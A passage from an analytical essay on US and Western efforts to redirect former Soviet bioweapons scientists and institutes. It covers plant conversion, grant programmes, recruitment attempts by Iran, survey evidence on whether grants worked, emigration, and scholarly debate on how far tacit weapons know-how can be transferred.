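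Neither the State Department nor the National Research Council published sales figures for Berdsk, so it's hard to know whether the plant became profitable. The council called it the only significant conversion of a biological production plant that the United States supported in Russia. Biopreparat had six standby weapons plants, including Stepnogorsk, so one modernised factory is a modest result for a programme whose first objective was to convert such plants.

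The initiative had fewer results to show for its other objective, speeding up work on drugs and vaccines. The State Department's list of results from the start-up money includes flu surveillance in Siberia, closer contact with parts of the Biopreparat complex and help for several institutes to meet international laboratory and manufacturing standards, but no new drugs or vaccines. According to the National Research Council, one former Biopreparat institute, which it did not name, used this help to prepare for profitable production of several lines of drugs. The institute's director said in 2006 that contact with American specialists mattered to him as much as the money.

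In 2008 the State Department also began to guarantee loans from a Russian bank to small biotechnology companies. The best known borrower was Biocad, founded in 2001, which took a $2 million loan to expand its manufacturing and repaid it. By 2010 Biocad had eight drugs on the market, and in 2012 it began to work with Pfizer on a haemophilia treatment. Biocad shows that a Russian biotechnology firm could grow quickly if it could borrow, but it is weaker evidence about redirection, because the National Research Council did not report how many Biocad staff had worked on weapons. Other borrowers ran into administrative difficulties, and the State Department ended the scheme.

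Biopreparat had a much larger commercial business, which did not depend on any of these programmes. By 2003 it was a joint-stock company with 20 industrial enterprises, 36,000 production workers and 6,000 scientists and specialists. According to the National Research Council's summary of its brochure for that year, it made 1,000 products and accounted for 35 per cent of Russia's output of medical products. The brochure is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible because Biopreparat had been supplying Soviet medicine all along. Its factories kept their civilian customers after the weapons orders stopped. The research institutes had depended much more on the state, and most had no such trade to fall back on.

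### Governments as buyers

Western governments were the steadiest customers for the research institutes. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* records that by 2012 US agencies had used the ISTC's partner system to fund 207 life-science projects in Russia, worth about $122 million. The Defense Department's two research agencies provided $40 million of this, the Department of Health and Human Services $31 million and the Agriculture Department $23 million. The BioIndustry Initiative spent $12.5 million on 20 projects through the same system. The State Department paid for another 273 projects, worth $64 million, from its regular ISTC grants.

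Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs* lists Boeing, BASF, Bayer and Samsung among the ISTC's clients. But private companies provided only a small share of the center's funding, and only two of those four had much to do with biology.

Some of the success stories also relied on government money. In 1999 Bozheyeva and colleagues presented the immunology institute at Lyubuchany, near Moscow, as a model for Kazakhstan to follow. It had won $1 million from the ISTC, as well as money from NASA, the Soros Foundation, the European Union and Britain's Royal Society. Salaries there had risen to between $400 and $600 a month, when a typical Russian scientist earned no more than $50, and specialists who had left were coming back. But all the funding that Bozheyeva and colleagues list came from public bodies and a foundation. The institute had become very good at winning grants and had not yet shown that it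 could survive without them.

### Farming

Customers were easier to find for agricultural work. The Agriculture Ministry's former weapons network included an institute at Vladimir, east of Moscow, that worked on livestock diseases. A research institute in Vladimir, apparently the same one, later built a substantial animal vaccine business that competed with private companies. The National Research Council described the institute's company as a way to bring its research to market.

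NARVAC, a Russian company, makes veterinary vaccines, tests and treatments. It worked for many years with scientists at the US Agriculture Department. In one project they isolated strains of Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, and used them to develop a simpler test of how dangerous a strain is. NARVAC also helped a Russian diagnostic centre sell tests for livestock diseases. In one of the few cases where an industry paid to have its own problem solved, an association of American pork producers gave the centre's American partner, New Horizon Diagnostics, money to finish a test for a respiratory and reproductive disease of pigs.

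Kazakhstan had a similar success at Otar, where a Soviet institute had studied viruses and fungi that attack livestock and crops. Moscow cut off its funding in 1991, the director and some of the specialists left for Russia, and the staff shrank from more than 400 people to 230. But Bozheyeva and colleagues found that by 1999 the institute's vaccine plant could meet all of Kazakhstan's demand for veterinary vaccines, diagnostics and antisera, and that it had commercial ties with farms that needed them. The institute was also trying to breed wheat that better resisted rust, a fungal disease.

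Otar and Stepnogorsk were both in Kazakhstan, and from 1993 both belonged to its National Center for Biotechnology. Otar had much less military equipment to remove, and Bozheyeva and colleagues thought it could make the transition on its own. Local farmers already needed its vaccine against a disease of Kazakh sheep, so it had a guaranteed market of some size, whereas insulin from Stepnogorsk would have had to compete with imports. The anti-plague institute in Almaty, whose equipment had always suited civilian work, also did better than Stepnogorsk. It kept 332 of its roughly 450 staff, with support from the Health Ministry and some foreign grants.

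Not all agricultural research turned into sales. The Agriculture Department's poultry project at Obolensk was still producing material for field trials in a phase that ended in 2011. Joint studies of brucellosis, an infection of cattle, identified the most promising Russian and American vaccines and improved vaccination in Russia. These projects were useful to farmers and to public health, but governments paid for the research.

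### Why world demand passed most institutes by

The former weapons institutes had thousands of trained microbiologists and the global market for medicines was enormous, but they lacked buyers, partly for reasons unrelated to weapons. Most biotechnology projects fail in any country, and the National Research Council found that American companies generally expected better returns in other countries. Russian researchers also had few technologies that were cheaper or clearly better than imports.

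The Engelhardt Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow, which was outside Biopreparat, shows how hard the market was. It worked with an American national laboratory, and later with Motorola and Hewlett-Packard, on biochips that identify the germs infecting a patient. Its test took 18 hours, compared with six to ten weeks for the standard method. Russian hospitals adopted the chips, but large multinational firms continued to dominate the market elsewhere. An institute with a military past and a less impressive product had little reason to expect to do better.

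Manufacturing standards were probably the largest practical obstacle. Drug regulators accept medicines only from factories that follow Good Manufacturing Practice, which covers cleanliness, equipment, record-keeping and the testing of each batch. Good Laboratory Practice is the equivalent for safety studies. Soviet weapons plants had excellent containment to keep germs in, but a drug factory must also keep contaminants out of the product and document that it has done so. The plants in Kazakhstan lacked these quality systems, and Western drug companies would not invest without them.

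Upgrades were expensive. In 1999 the United States spent about $500,000 on one facility for breeding small rodents at Pushchino, south of Moscow, so that it could carry out internationally certified tests. More than a decade later, a drug-testing centre that worked with the ISTC was still one of the few in Russia with modern facilities.

Other obstacles came more directly from the institutes' weapons past. Investors had reason to worry about contamination and about what the public would think of medicine from an anthrax plant. The evidence that these worries kept companies away is mostly what officials believed, since they did not publish cases of companies that had withdrawn for this reason. One of the American goals at Stepnogorsk was to reassure Western companies that Kazakhstan had put the past behind it. According to the National Research Council, the Defense Department also planned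 to remove equipment at Vector, Obolensk and two other Russian sites if it had weapons potential or discouraged Western partners. Security was a more tangible burden, because institutes that stored dangerous germs needed guards and access controls, which added to their costs and made visits difficult.

The size of the plants also hurt them. The state pays for a standby weapons factory to be able to produce a great deal in a short time, even if it stands idle for years, but a commercial factory has to be busy most of the time to cover its costs. Stepnogorsk and the neighbouring Progress plant had about 500,000 square metres of production space between them, more than Kazakhstan's market for medicines could have filled. They had once supplied a much larger country. After 1991 foreign drug companies moved into Kazakhstan while local plants were still reorganising, and Russian factories that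 had been part of the same system became competitors.

Ownership and intellectual property were less visible problems. A foreign partner needs to know who owns an institute's buildings, who is responsible for its debts and who can license its discoveries. Biomedpreparat owed money to its workers, its energy suppliers and the government. The Western programmes also complicated licensing. If the United States had paid for a project, the US government held exclusive rights to license any resulting invention in America, so a company that wanted to sell the product there would need an agreement with it as well as with the institute. In 2013 the National Research Council treated the protection of inventions as a condition for further growth, which suggests that companies were still worried about it.

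Finally, the institutes' managers had spent their careers filling state orders and had little experience of finding out what customers wanted, or whether their product was better or cheaper than a competitor's. The National Research Council also complained that Russian businesses seldom took the several years needed to build a relationship with a foreign partner. Language barriers made this harder. The ISTC ran courses on commercialisation as well as laboratory standards, and institute directors later credited it with developing a group of scientific managers who spoke English. Training could improve managers' skills within a few years, but it could not pay for a new factory, so it helped most at institutes with something small and specialised to sell.

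### Hiring a person or buying an institute

Employers were more interested in individual scientists than in their institutes. Biomedpreparat, the plant at Stepnogorsk, lost 500 of its 700 biotechnologists between 1992 and 1999. Bozheyeva and colleagues found that most of them went to commercial organisations or moved to Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and other former Soviet states, while a few found jobs at a neighbouring institute. Those who left were generally accomplished specialists who were confident of finding work. Many of the plant's scientists thus found new work through the labour market while its conversion was failing. Some scientists from the Russian institutes also found jobs in the West.

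It makes sense that people moved more easily than institutes. A company could hire a microbiologist and train her in its own procedures, in a factory that already met the standards, whereas investing in an institute also meant taking on its buildings, debts, security rules and surplus staff. The spin-off companies in Russia fell between the two. Bioprogress leased only a renovated pilot plant from its parent institute, and the lead scientist on the antibody tests had a stake in the companies that sold them. These arrangements let a small team earn money from its expertise while the institute remained the state's responsibility.

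Demand for individuals was uneven, however. The people who left Stepnogorsk for good jobs had the most marketable skills, and many others did not find such work. A Russian research institute estimated that the number of scientists in the former Soviet Union fell from 3.4 million to 1.3 million over about a decade, and people who had spent years in laboratories ended up in unskilled jobs. These figures cover all of science, so they don't show how weapons specialists fared compared with other scientists.

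The American experts who visited Stepnogorsk in 1998 were looking for ways to give the plant civilian work while keeping its existing staff together. But when commercial employers hired the strongest scientists, the remaining team became less attractive to investors and even more dependent on grants. A programme meant only to give scientists a living could have accepted this and helped them move. But Western governments also wanted to know where the scientists were, and it was much easier to keep track of them at an institute that auditors visited regularly than in hundreds of separate jobs across several countries.

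## Did the payments keep scientists from working for hostile states?

The payments probably made some scientists less willing to work for hostile states, but nobody has shown how many they stopped. Journalists and officials have publicly identified only a few germ-weapons scientists who took such work, and some of the reasons for that low number are unrelated to the payments.

In 2000 officials from the State and Defense Departments told GAO that the American programmes had denied Iran and other countries access to expertise at more than 15 former weapons institutes. They supported this claim with classified evidence, which GAO left out of its public report. Outsiders can't tell whether that evidence was, for example, intercepted offers or assurances from the directors who received the money.

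The officials also pointed to the 1,655 people on ISTC projects, but this is only a count of people paid. If none of them would ever have considered working for Iran, the figure would have been just as high.

### Refusals

Officials at three of the six institutes that GAO visited in 1999 said that countries of concern had approached them about questionable dual-use research. They said they had refused because of the pledge they had made in return for American aid. This is fairly good evidence, since it comes from the people who received the offers. But they were talking to auditors from the government that funded them, and would have had little reason to admit accepting an offer.

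*Iranians, Bioweapons in Mind, Lure Needy Ex-Soviet Scientists* (Miller and Broad, 1998), a New York Times article, describes interviews with more than a dozen former weapons scientists who had been in contact with Iran. Two said Iranians had asked them specifically to help make biological weapons. The other approaches were vaguer. They usually began with a call or a faxed letter proposing scientific cooperation, followed by hints of large sums of money and an invitation to Tehran.

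One delegation visited an institute outside Moscow that had once studied how to destroy crops. Its staff had shrunk from 1,200 to 276. Yuri Spiridonov, a herbicide specialist there, noticed that only half of the visitors were scientists, and some of their questions troubled him. He turned down their invitations because he distrusted their intentions and did not want to endanger his growing ties with Western scientists and companies, but three of his colleagues visited Tehran.

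Valery Lipkin, deputy head of a Moscow biochemistry institute, kept asking the Iranians what he would do in Tehran and never got an answer. A friend at the Russian science ministry warned him that an Iranian visa would not help his chances of working with Americans. He refused too. GAO visited a branch of Lipkin's institute a year after the article appeared, so his refusal may be one of the three it reported.

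Both men valued their access to Western science, which supports the officials' case. But they were also suspicious of the Iranians and might have refused for that reason alone.

Other scientists refused before the first ISTC grants of 1994. Gennadi Lepyoshkin, the former director of Stepnogorsk, told Miller and Broad that Iranian middlemen had approached him in 1991 and that he had broken off contact. Russian scientists also said that Iran had tried to recruit from the leading weapons laboratories shortly after that year's Gulf War and had largely failed. These early refusals show that scientists had reasons besides the grants to say no, but they don't prove that the same people would have held out through another seven years of falling pay.

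The mass exodus of weapons specialists that the press predicted in 1992 never came. Schweitzer, the ISTC's first director, suggested several reasons in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). Schweitzer thought that most scientists still attached to sensitive laboratories were loyal to Russia and to their institutes, and would not respond to unknown foreigners without official permission. Schweitzer also thought that many Russians distrusted Muslim countries, and that biology there offered little to a scientist who wanted to be in the mainstream of research. Tucker, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, added that few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money.

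The grants could not have outbid Iran. Tucker put ISTC grants at $400 to $700 a month, while the Iranians were offering as much as $5,000. If the grants worked, it was probably because most scientists already wanted to stay and needed only enough money to do so.

### Scientists who went

Russian scientists told Miller and Broad that at least five of their colleagues had gone to work in Iran, and that others had accepted contracts to do research for Tehran while living in Russia. One scientist had met three former colleagues from a Moldovan institute in Tehran. They told him that their institute had no heat, electricity or money for salaries. Their story fits the theory behind the grants, that desperate people would accept offers that others refused. But colleagues named a Moscow biologist who had taken a teaching post in Iran more than seven years earlier, before the ISTC existed. Iran's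 mission to the United Nations said that foreign scientists in the country did only peaceful research.

Other reports came from sources with an interest in the matter. An Iranian opposition group claimed in January 1999 that an Iranian general had recruited several Russian scientists, some on one-year contracts. Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, told American intelligence agencies that several specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*. The Congressional Research Service noted that some American experts had challenged his claims.

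Later estimates are not fully independent. Schweitzer's reference to a "half-dozen" scientists in Iran comes from the New York Times interviews, and Tucker relied on the same article. In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, a 2002 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Shalkovskyi concluded that chemical and biological weapons experts had left Russia "to a very limited degree", that Iran and Syria had hired some, and that the American programmes appeared effective. But the thesis is based on newspapers, journals and websites, so it probably reflects much of the same reporting.

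Counting emigrants would miss much of the outflow of expertise. Tucker worried that scientists might sell copies of weapons documents, and Schweitzer thought information was most likely to leak during short, officially approved trips abroad. In 1996, 4,084 Russian researchers in all fields were working abroad on contracts of more than three months. Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of them were in countries that worried the West, but the published statistics grouped these countries under "other". Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the danger came increasingly from training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

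Some contact with Iran was legal and had Moscow's support. In May 1997 the Russian government sponsored a biotechnology fair in Tehran, and more than 100 leading biologists from former weapons programme institutes, including Vector and Obolensk, attended. Vector had permission to sell Iran hepatitis tests, but its director and American officials said that it had refused requests for dangerous strains and broader technical cooperation. An institute could therefore trade with Iran and keep its American grants without breaking any promise, as long as its staff refused requests of this kind.

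The small number of known cases also doesn't rule out serious harm. A National Academies review of the ISTC warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage without emigrating. It added that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage. The damage a few biologists could do depends on whether their skills would transfer to a new team.

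### Asking the scientists

The best attempt to measure the effect of the grants is a survey by Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They published the results in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (International Security, 2005). Ball had presented them in a December 2004 lecture, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* She said that, to her knowledge, no earlier study had systematically compared scientists who took part in American nonproliferation programmes with those who did not. The ISTC had by then been making grants for ten years.

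The sample consisted of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so they chose scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Half the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied and been turned down, and 38 per cent had never applied.

The survey's main question was whether the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. It also covered their sense of responsibility for how others used their research, their views on restricting weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and how they had adapted to the changes in Russian science.

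Twenty-one per cent of the scientists said they would consider working in one of the four countries. The figure was 12 per cent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 per cent among the rest. A conference paper from the same project, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reported that Russian grants made no such difference.

These percentages are slightly inconsistent. If half of the sample had grants, 12 and 25 per cent average to 18.5, not 21. Ball and Gerber may have weighted the answers, or the lecture summary may have simplified the figures. Either way, the 13-point gap between the two groups is too large to be explained by chance. Between two random samples of 300 people, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points. The respondents were clustered in 20 institutes, which widens that margin, though probably not to 13 points.

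Women, older scientists and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing to go as those who had not. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later article based on the same survey, found that younger scientists were also more likely to put individual interests ahead of social responsibility.

The age results raise doubts about the programmes' targeting, because American reviewers favoured projects staffed by senior weapons scientists. These scientists had the most dangerous knowledge, but if the survey is right, they were less likely than their junior colleagues to consider leaving. Junior staff whom the institutes had laid off could not apply for grants, because applications had to go through an institute.

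The result on Russian grants is a clue to how Western grants might have worked. If the benefit came only from extra income, Russian grants should have helped too, unless they were much smaller. Western grants also brought collaborators, travel and the prospect of more foreign work, all of which a scientist could lose by moving to Tehran. Spiridonov and Lipkin had described much the same calculation.

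### Did the grants cause the difference?

Ball told her audience that the survey showed "the programs work", but nobody assigned the grants at random. To win one, a scientist needed an idea that interested foreigners, a director willing to submit it and, usually, colleagues who knew how to write a proposal. Scientists with those advantages probably already had better prospects in the West, and so less reason to consider working for North Korea. They might have given the same survey answers without the money.

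Selection could also have biased the survey in the other direction, because officials sometimes funded weak projects at institutes that particularly worried them. If scientists there were more tempted to leave, the survey would understate the effect of the grants. But Ball and Gerber found that a weapons background made no difference to scientists' willingness to work for hostile states, so this bias is probably the smaller of the two.

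Adjusting for age, sex and city would remove part of the problem, but researchers cannot adjust for things they didn't measure, such as ambition, good English or relatives in the West. The most useful comparison would be between scientists who won grants and scientists who applied and failed, since both groups wanted Western money enough to apply. In her lecture, Ball grouped the failed applicants with the people who had never applied. There were only about 70 failed applicants, so a separate estimate for them would have been rough.

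The answers are also doubtful. The State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme, and grant holders had good reason to give the answer the funder wanted, so part of the 13-point gap may be caution. The funder also had an interest in the result, since the findings that a fifth of scientists might leave and that grants reduced the risk both supported continued funding, which Ball and Gerber recommended. That doesn't make either finding wrong, but an independent repeat of the survey would have been useful.

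Even honest survey answers showed only what scientists would consider. If 21 per cent of the 5,000 senior biological scientists counted by an ISTC official were open to such work, that would be more than a thousand people, but the public record contains only about a handful who took it. A scientist may say yes to a hypothetical job because he is angry about his pay, then turn down a real one because his wife won't move. Grants may well change survey answers but have little effect on the few scientists who would actually go.

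The main question also left out help given without moving, such as paid advice by e-mail, and the published results don't show whether grants made such help less likely.

### What a sound comparison would need

The State Department could have run a good test of whether the payments worked. In March 2001 it had money for only about a third of the proposals that met its criteria. It could have chosen among them by lottery, perhaps after funding a few it considered urgent, and then followed the funded and unfunded scientists for five years. Failing that, it could have compared the proposals that only just won funding with those that only just missed it.

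Researchers would then have had to record what scientists did as well as what they said, including each scientist's workplace, foreign contracts, trips to countries of concern, and any approaches from those countries' governments. They would also have needed to trace people who had left their institutes, because a survey of current staff would miss them. Schweitzer reported that tens of thousands of weapons specialists had gone to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities, and that Chinese organisations were said to be recruiting retired aerospace specialists in the Urals.

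The pledge complicates any such design because it bound the whole institute. A grant to one laboratory might also have discouraged unfunded scientists in the institute's other laboratories from working for hostile states. The proper comparison would therefore be between institutes, but there were only about 50.

A harder problem is that defections are rare. Suppose that one scientist in a hundred would work for a hostile state without a grant, and that grants cut this to one in two hundred. To detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 4,700 people in each group, or more than 9,000 in all. That is nearly twice the number of senior scientists in the ISTC official's estimate. Even a perfectly run experiment might have found no effect if the programme was halving the risk. This is a good reason to study intermediate steps that are more common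 than defections, such as foreign contacts and contracts, and not to treat the lack of proof as evidence of failure.

Defenders of the programmes could reasonably say that officials could not wait for such evidence. The early biological projects cost about $20 million. If one or two experts could advance a hostile weapons programme by years, even a small reduction in the chance of that would be worth the money. The projects also gave Americans access to more than 30 institutes, where they could meet scientists and hear whether foreigners had approached them. American participants told the Congressional Research Service that personal and institutional relationships might do a lot to prevent proliferation. Officials also had classified evidence, which may have been strong.

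The argument from low cost is persuasive for the early grants, but it would justify almost any cheap programme aimed at a sufficiently frightening danger. It became weaker after 2000, when the planned budget grew more than tenfold and a proper evaluation would have cost little by comparison. It also assumes that the grants did not do harm at home by keeping weapons teams together.

### Leaving for the West

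Officials at the six institutes GAO visited said that most of the scientists who left had gone to the United States or Europe. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, estimated in the late 1990s that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. That is about 3 per cent of Biopreparat's roughly 9,000 scientists and engineers, but nobody knew how many of the 300 were in hostile states. Many more stayed in Russia and changed jobs. According to Schweitzer, over 95 per cent of Russian researchers looking for a new profession remained in the country.

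Once a scientist took a job in a European laboratory, Iran could no longer hire them, at least not cheaply, and no redirection programme had to pay for the move. Western employers were competing with hostile states for the same people, and they could offer better science, safer lives and often better prospects for the scientists' children. But there is little public information about most of these emigrants, and those whose careers are well documented were unusual people.

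Vladimir Pasechnik, whose defection in 1989 exposed the programme, worked for about a decade at a British government microbiology centre at Porton Down. He started a biotechnology company in 2000 and died the following year. Ken Alibek, who left in 1992, advised the American government, testified before Congress and became a biodefence researcher and executive. The Los Angeles Times reported that, by his own count, he had brought in about $28 million in federal money. That is more than the United States spent on all its research projects with the former bioweapons institutes between 1994 and 1999, although Alibek's total covers a longer period and paid for much more than his salary. Sergei Popov, who had worked at both Vector and Obolensk, moved to the West in the early 1990s, did research at a university in Texas and later joined Alibek in biodefence work in Virginia.

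None of the three careers owed much to ordinary commercial demand. Pasechnik and Alibek were defectors with secrets to tell, and governments paid for much of their later work. Alibek and Popov found work in biodefence because they understood biological weapons. Pasechnik and Alibek had also left before the ISTC made its first grant, and Popov left at about the time it did. Their cases show that the West could absorb weapons experts, but not what the grants achieved.

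Alibek was a main source for the claim that his former colleagues had gone to hostile states, and much of the money he brought in depended on official concern about biological weapons. He may have been right, but witnesses with less at stake would be more convincing.

### Visas instead of grants

The United States also let weapons scientists immigrate. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 set aside up to 750 immigrant visas over four years, not counting spouses and children, for scientists and engineers from the former Soviet states with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields. They could qualify without the job offer that American law normally required of immigrants in the same category. Congress revived the scheme in 2002 and raised the limit to 950.

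A visa had some clear advantages over a grant. It moved the scientist away from poor pay and foreign recruiters in Russia, and from a Russian government that might one day want to restart the weapons programme. It did not require a new project every two or three years. Russia had to approve each ISTC grant but not each visa, although a scientist who knew state secrets might still have trouble getting permission to leave.

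However, the limit of 750 visas was low. Even if biologists had taken them all, the visas would have covered 15 per cent of the ISTC official's figure of 5,000 senior scientists, and biologists had to share them with nuclear and missile specialists. A visa also did not come with a job. *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists*, an opinion article by Eisner in The Scientist, described people with backgrounds in classified Soviet military research who had already reached the United States and were still looking for research jobs. Eisner argued that they could contribute to the American economy, but also that each had the potential to help a weapons programme in a country such as Iraq.

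Emigration also made more sense for scientists who were young, spoke English or had published widely, because they could do well abroad. A 55-year-old specialist had far less to gain if he had an elderly mother, a subsidised flat and a career's worth of secret papers that he could not show to an employer. His family ties made him unlikely to accept a post in Tehran or to use an American visa, so a grant at home was the more realistic offer.

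## How much of a weapons scientist's skill can be passed on?

Officials feared an outflow of weapons scientists because they assumed that a scientist who left Obolensk for Tehran would take along the ability to make weapons, and that the new employer could use it. Scholars who have since studied past weapons programmes think that much of this ability depended on the colleagues, equipment and managers the scientist would have left behind.

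### Why one expert seemed enough

According to *Building a Forward Line of Defense*, by Luongo, Averre and colleagues, Alibek said publicly that roughly 100 former Soviet scientists could create a biological weapon from beginning to end. Schweitzer thought that about 25,000 people from the complex posed a real proliferation risk. The estimates probably differ so much because Alibek counted people who understood a whole weapon, while Schweitzer seems to have counted anyone who could make a useful contribution. If Alibek was right, only about one person in 600 in the complex had this knowledge, but recruiting that person would have helped a hostile state greatly.

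The same fear later extended to biologists who had never worked on weapons. In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted a terrorist attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons*, traced the prediction to a standard story that germs are everywhere and science keeps getting easier, which he admitted telling countless times in his own lectures. In 2015 Daniel Gerstein, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the world was one "rogue microbiologist" away from a potentially devastating attack.

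### Skill that people cannot write down

The main case against this view comes from Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist and social scientist, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an economist by training who did two years of field work in Kazakhstan. Both rely on the idea of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey.

Vogel studied a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* she concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon, which also took skills that the people at the plant had built up through experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a programme needed good management as well as expertise, and that its work had to be organised so that specialists could learn from each other.

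Much of the public debate over Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book is in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), which collects reviews and her reply. In his review, Philip Egert explains that she borrowed a distinction between two kinds of tacit knowledge from the sociologist Harry Collins. People can put the first kind into words, but only if someone stands beside them and notices what they are doing. The second kind is too complex or too unconscious to explain, and it passes between people only when they work together for a long time.

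Published papers leave out both kinds of skill. In 2012 the journal Science published an influenza experiment that many people worried terrorists could copy. The article was eight pages long, but the team had spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years carrying it out.

Vogel made a similar point about a New York group that built a synthetic polio virus in 2002 from commercially available materials. Her article in the CIA's journal, *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, reports that one step worked only after the researchers had learned to recognise by sight and feel when a preparation was ready. People without that experience failed, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials.

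The skill is also spread across specialists. A virologist cannot easily take over from a biochemist, and members of a good team learn over time whom to ask about what. When the team breaks up, they lose these connections as well as each other's skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from American nuclear weapons. Many specialists retired after the Cold War, and when the government needed more of a foam used on Trident missile warheads, it struggled to reproduce the material and costs rose.

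This argument supports part of the brain-drain fear. If the skill is held by people and not recorded in documents, a state that wants it has to recruit people. But the argument casts doubt on how much a state would gain by recruiting them one at a time.

### When weapons work moved

Nobody has published a detailed account of what a former Soviet scientist achieved in a foreign weapons programme, so the best available evidence comes from transfers of work within the Soviet and US programmes. These should have been easier than passing skills to a foreign programme because the same government paid for both sites, the staff spoke the same language, and the new site could ask the old one for help. Even so, Egert reports that both countries ran into long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they moved weapons work between sites or teams.

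The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk shows how long moving weapons work to a new site could take. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 was still under development, and the Soviet programme completed the production process only at Stepnogorsk in the early 1980s. Some of that time would have been needed even without the move. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a much smaller biological programme. It lost know-how when it moved this work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, and it never produced a working biological weapon.

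Secrecy also made it harder to share knowledge, as did the distance between Soviet institutes, rivalry among officials, and staff who sometimes falsified their results. Institutes often did not learn of each other's progress. This fits Alibek's low figure, because few people would come to understand the whole program when each part was kept secret from the rest.

The programmes also achieved less than their budgets might suggest. The United States worked on biological weapons for almost three decades without producing one that suited its armed forces. The Soviet Union spent enormous sums in its last two decades but, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered germs. Her account may be compatible with officials' estimate that Soviet scientists were 20 years ahead of the Americans, because the officials were judging understanding rather than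 finished weapons. Iraq chose staff for their loyalty, and the head of South Africa's programme used his freedom from supervision to enrich himself.

### How far the history can be trusted

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, objected in the roundtable that the book never clearly defines success. He pointed out that the Sverdlovsk accident might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an accident is not a weapon, and that by "weapon" she means something tested and deliverable that can cause mass casualties. This definition is reasonable for judging an army's programme, but a government worried about terrorists also has to care about cruder attacks. Hymans also noted that the South African programme succeeded in its main task of making weapons for assassinations. An expert who could not give a state an arsenal might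 still help it make something smaller.

The effects of tacit knowledge are also difficult to separate from those of bad management. Soviet weapons scientists faced political interference, shortages and secrecy. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thought the programme was so troubled that its failures were weak evidence of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons. A better-run country might get more out of the same scientists.

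Montgomery's second criticism, which bears directly on emigration, was that the book mostly explains how organisations create knowledge, while an organisation that does this well may be bad at passing knowledge on. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that this needed more thought. So the historical evidence that weapons are hard to develop is stronger than the evidence about how much one experienced person can teach a new team.

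She did not claim the barriers were permanent, either. When Montgomery suggested letting hostile states waste their money on weapons that would not work, she disagreed, because what is impossible in one setting may be possible in another. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an article on scientists from a Kazakh weapons plant, warns that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are too crude for assessing the threat or designing policy.

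### What this means for each danger

If Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are broadly right, *outflow* through a single émigré is less dangerous than officials feared, though how much less depends on the host. A lone specialist could do little for a country with no team to join, but might be very useful to a capable team stuck on one problem. Klaus Fuchs, the atomic spy, passed his secrets to a Soviet project that already had excellent physicists who could use them.

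How much tacit knowledge the host gains also depends on the form of the help. A stolen report or an e-mailed answer conveys almost none, and a week's visit only a little. Someone who works beside the host's staff for several years can pass on much more, as can an institute that trains foreign students in its own laboratories. Parrish and Robinson saw such training as a growing danger. Three former colleagues who move together, like those a Russian scientist met in Tehran, are probably more useful to the host than three strangers, because they already know how to work with each other.

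Some individuals would still have mattered a great deal. A manager who knew how the parts of a weapons project fit together would have had a rarer skill than most laboratory specialists had. If Alibek's 100 were such managers, it would have made sense to track them closely wherever they worked, as well as paying thousands of others.

The same reasoning makes *preservation* more worrying. ISTC grants went to teams in their own institutes, often under their old directors, and these conditions help tacit knowledge survive. By contrast, most of Stepnogorsk's biotechnologists left for jobs elsewhere, and anyone who wanted to restore the plant's old capability would have had to find and reassemble them. Redirection may therefore have done less to prevent outflow, and more to preserve weapons expertise, than its supporters believed.

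Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not conclude that the grants were a mistake. According to Alex Spelling, a historian who reviewed her book, she favoured re-employing researchers in clusters, with close supervision so that the new arrangement did not just keep together a team that someone could exploit. A cluster is easier to watch than scattered individuals, but it is also more useful to a government that wants to restart the programme.

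Skills fade without use, so a team that spent ten years on livestock vaccines would have kept its general laboratory skills but probably lost some of its weapons-specific ones. Many of the institutes' junior staff, who do much of the hands-on work in any laboratory, had also left, so an institute that still had most of its scientists with doctorates may have lost more practical ability than you would guess from its staff list.

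The argument about tacit knowledge is mostly reassuring about the spread of papers and equipment, because a foreign laboratory that buys a fermenter or reads an article still has to learn how to use it. But ordinary scientific training also spreads tacit knowledge, and as more people learn a technique, the need for that knowledge stops being much of a barrier.

### Do better tools make the skill unnecessary?

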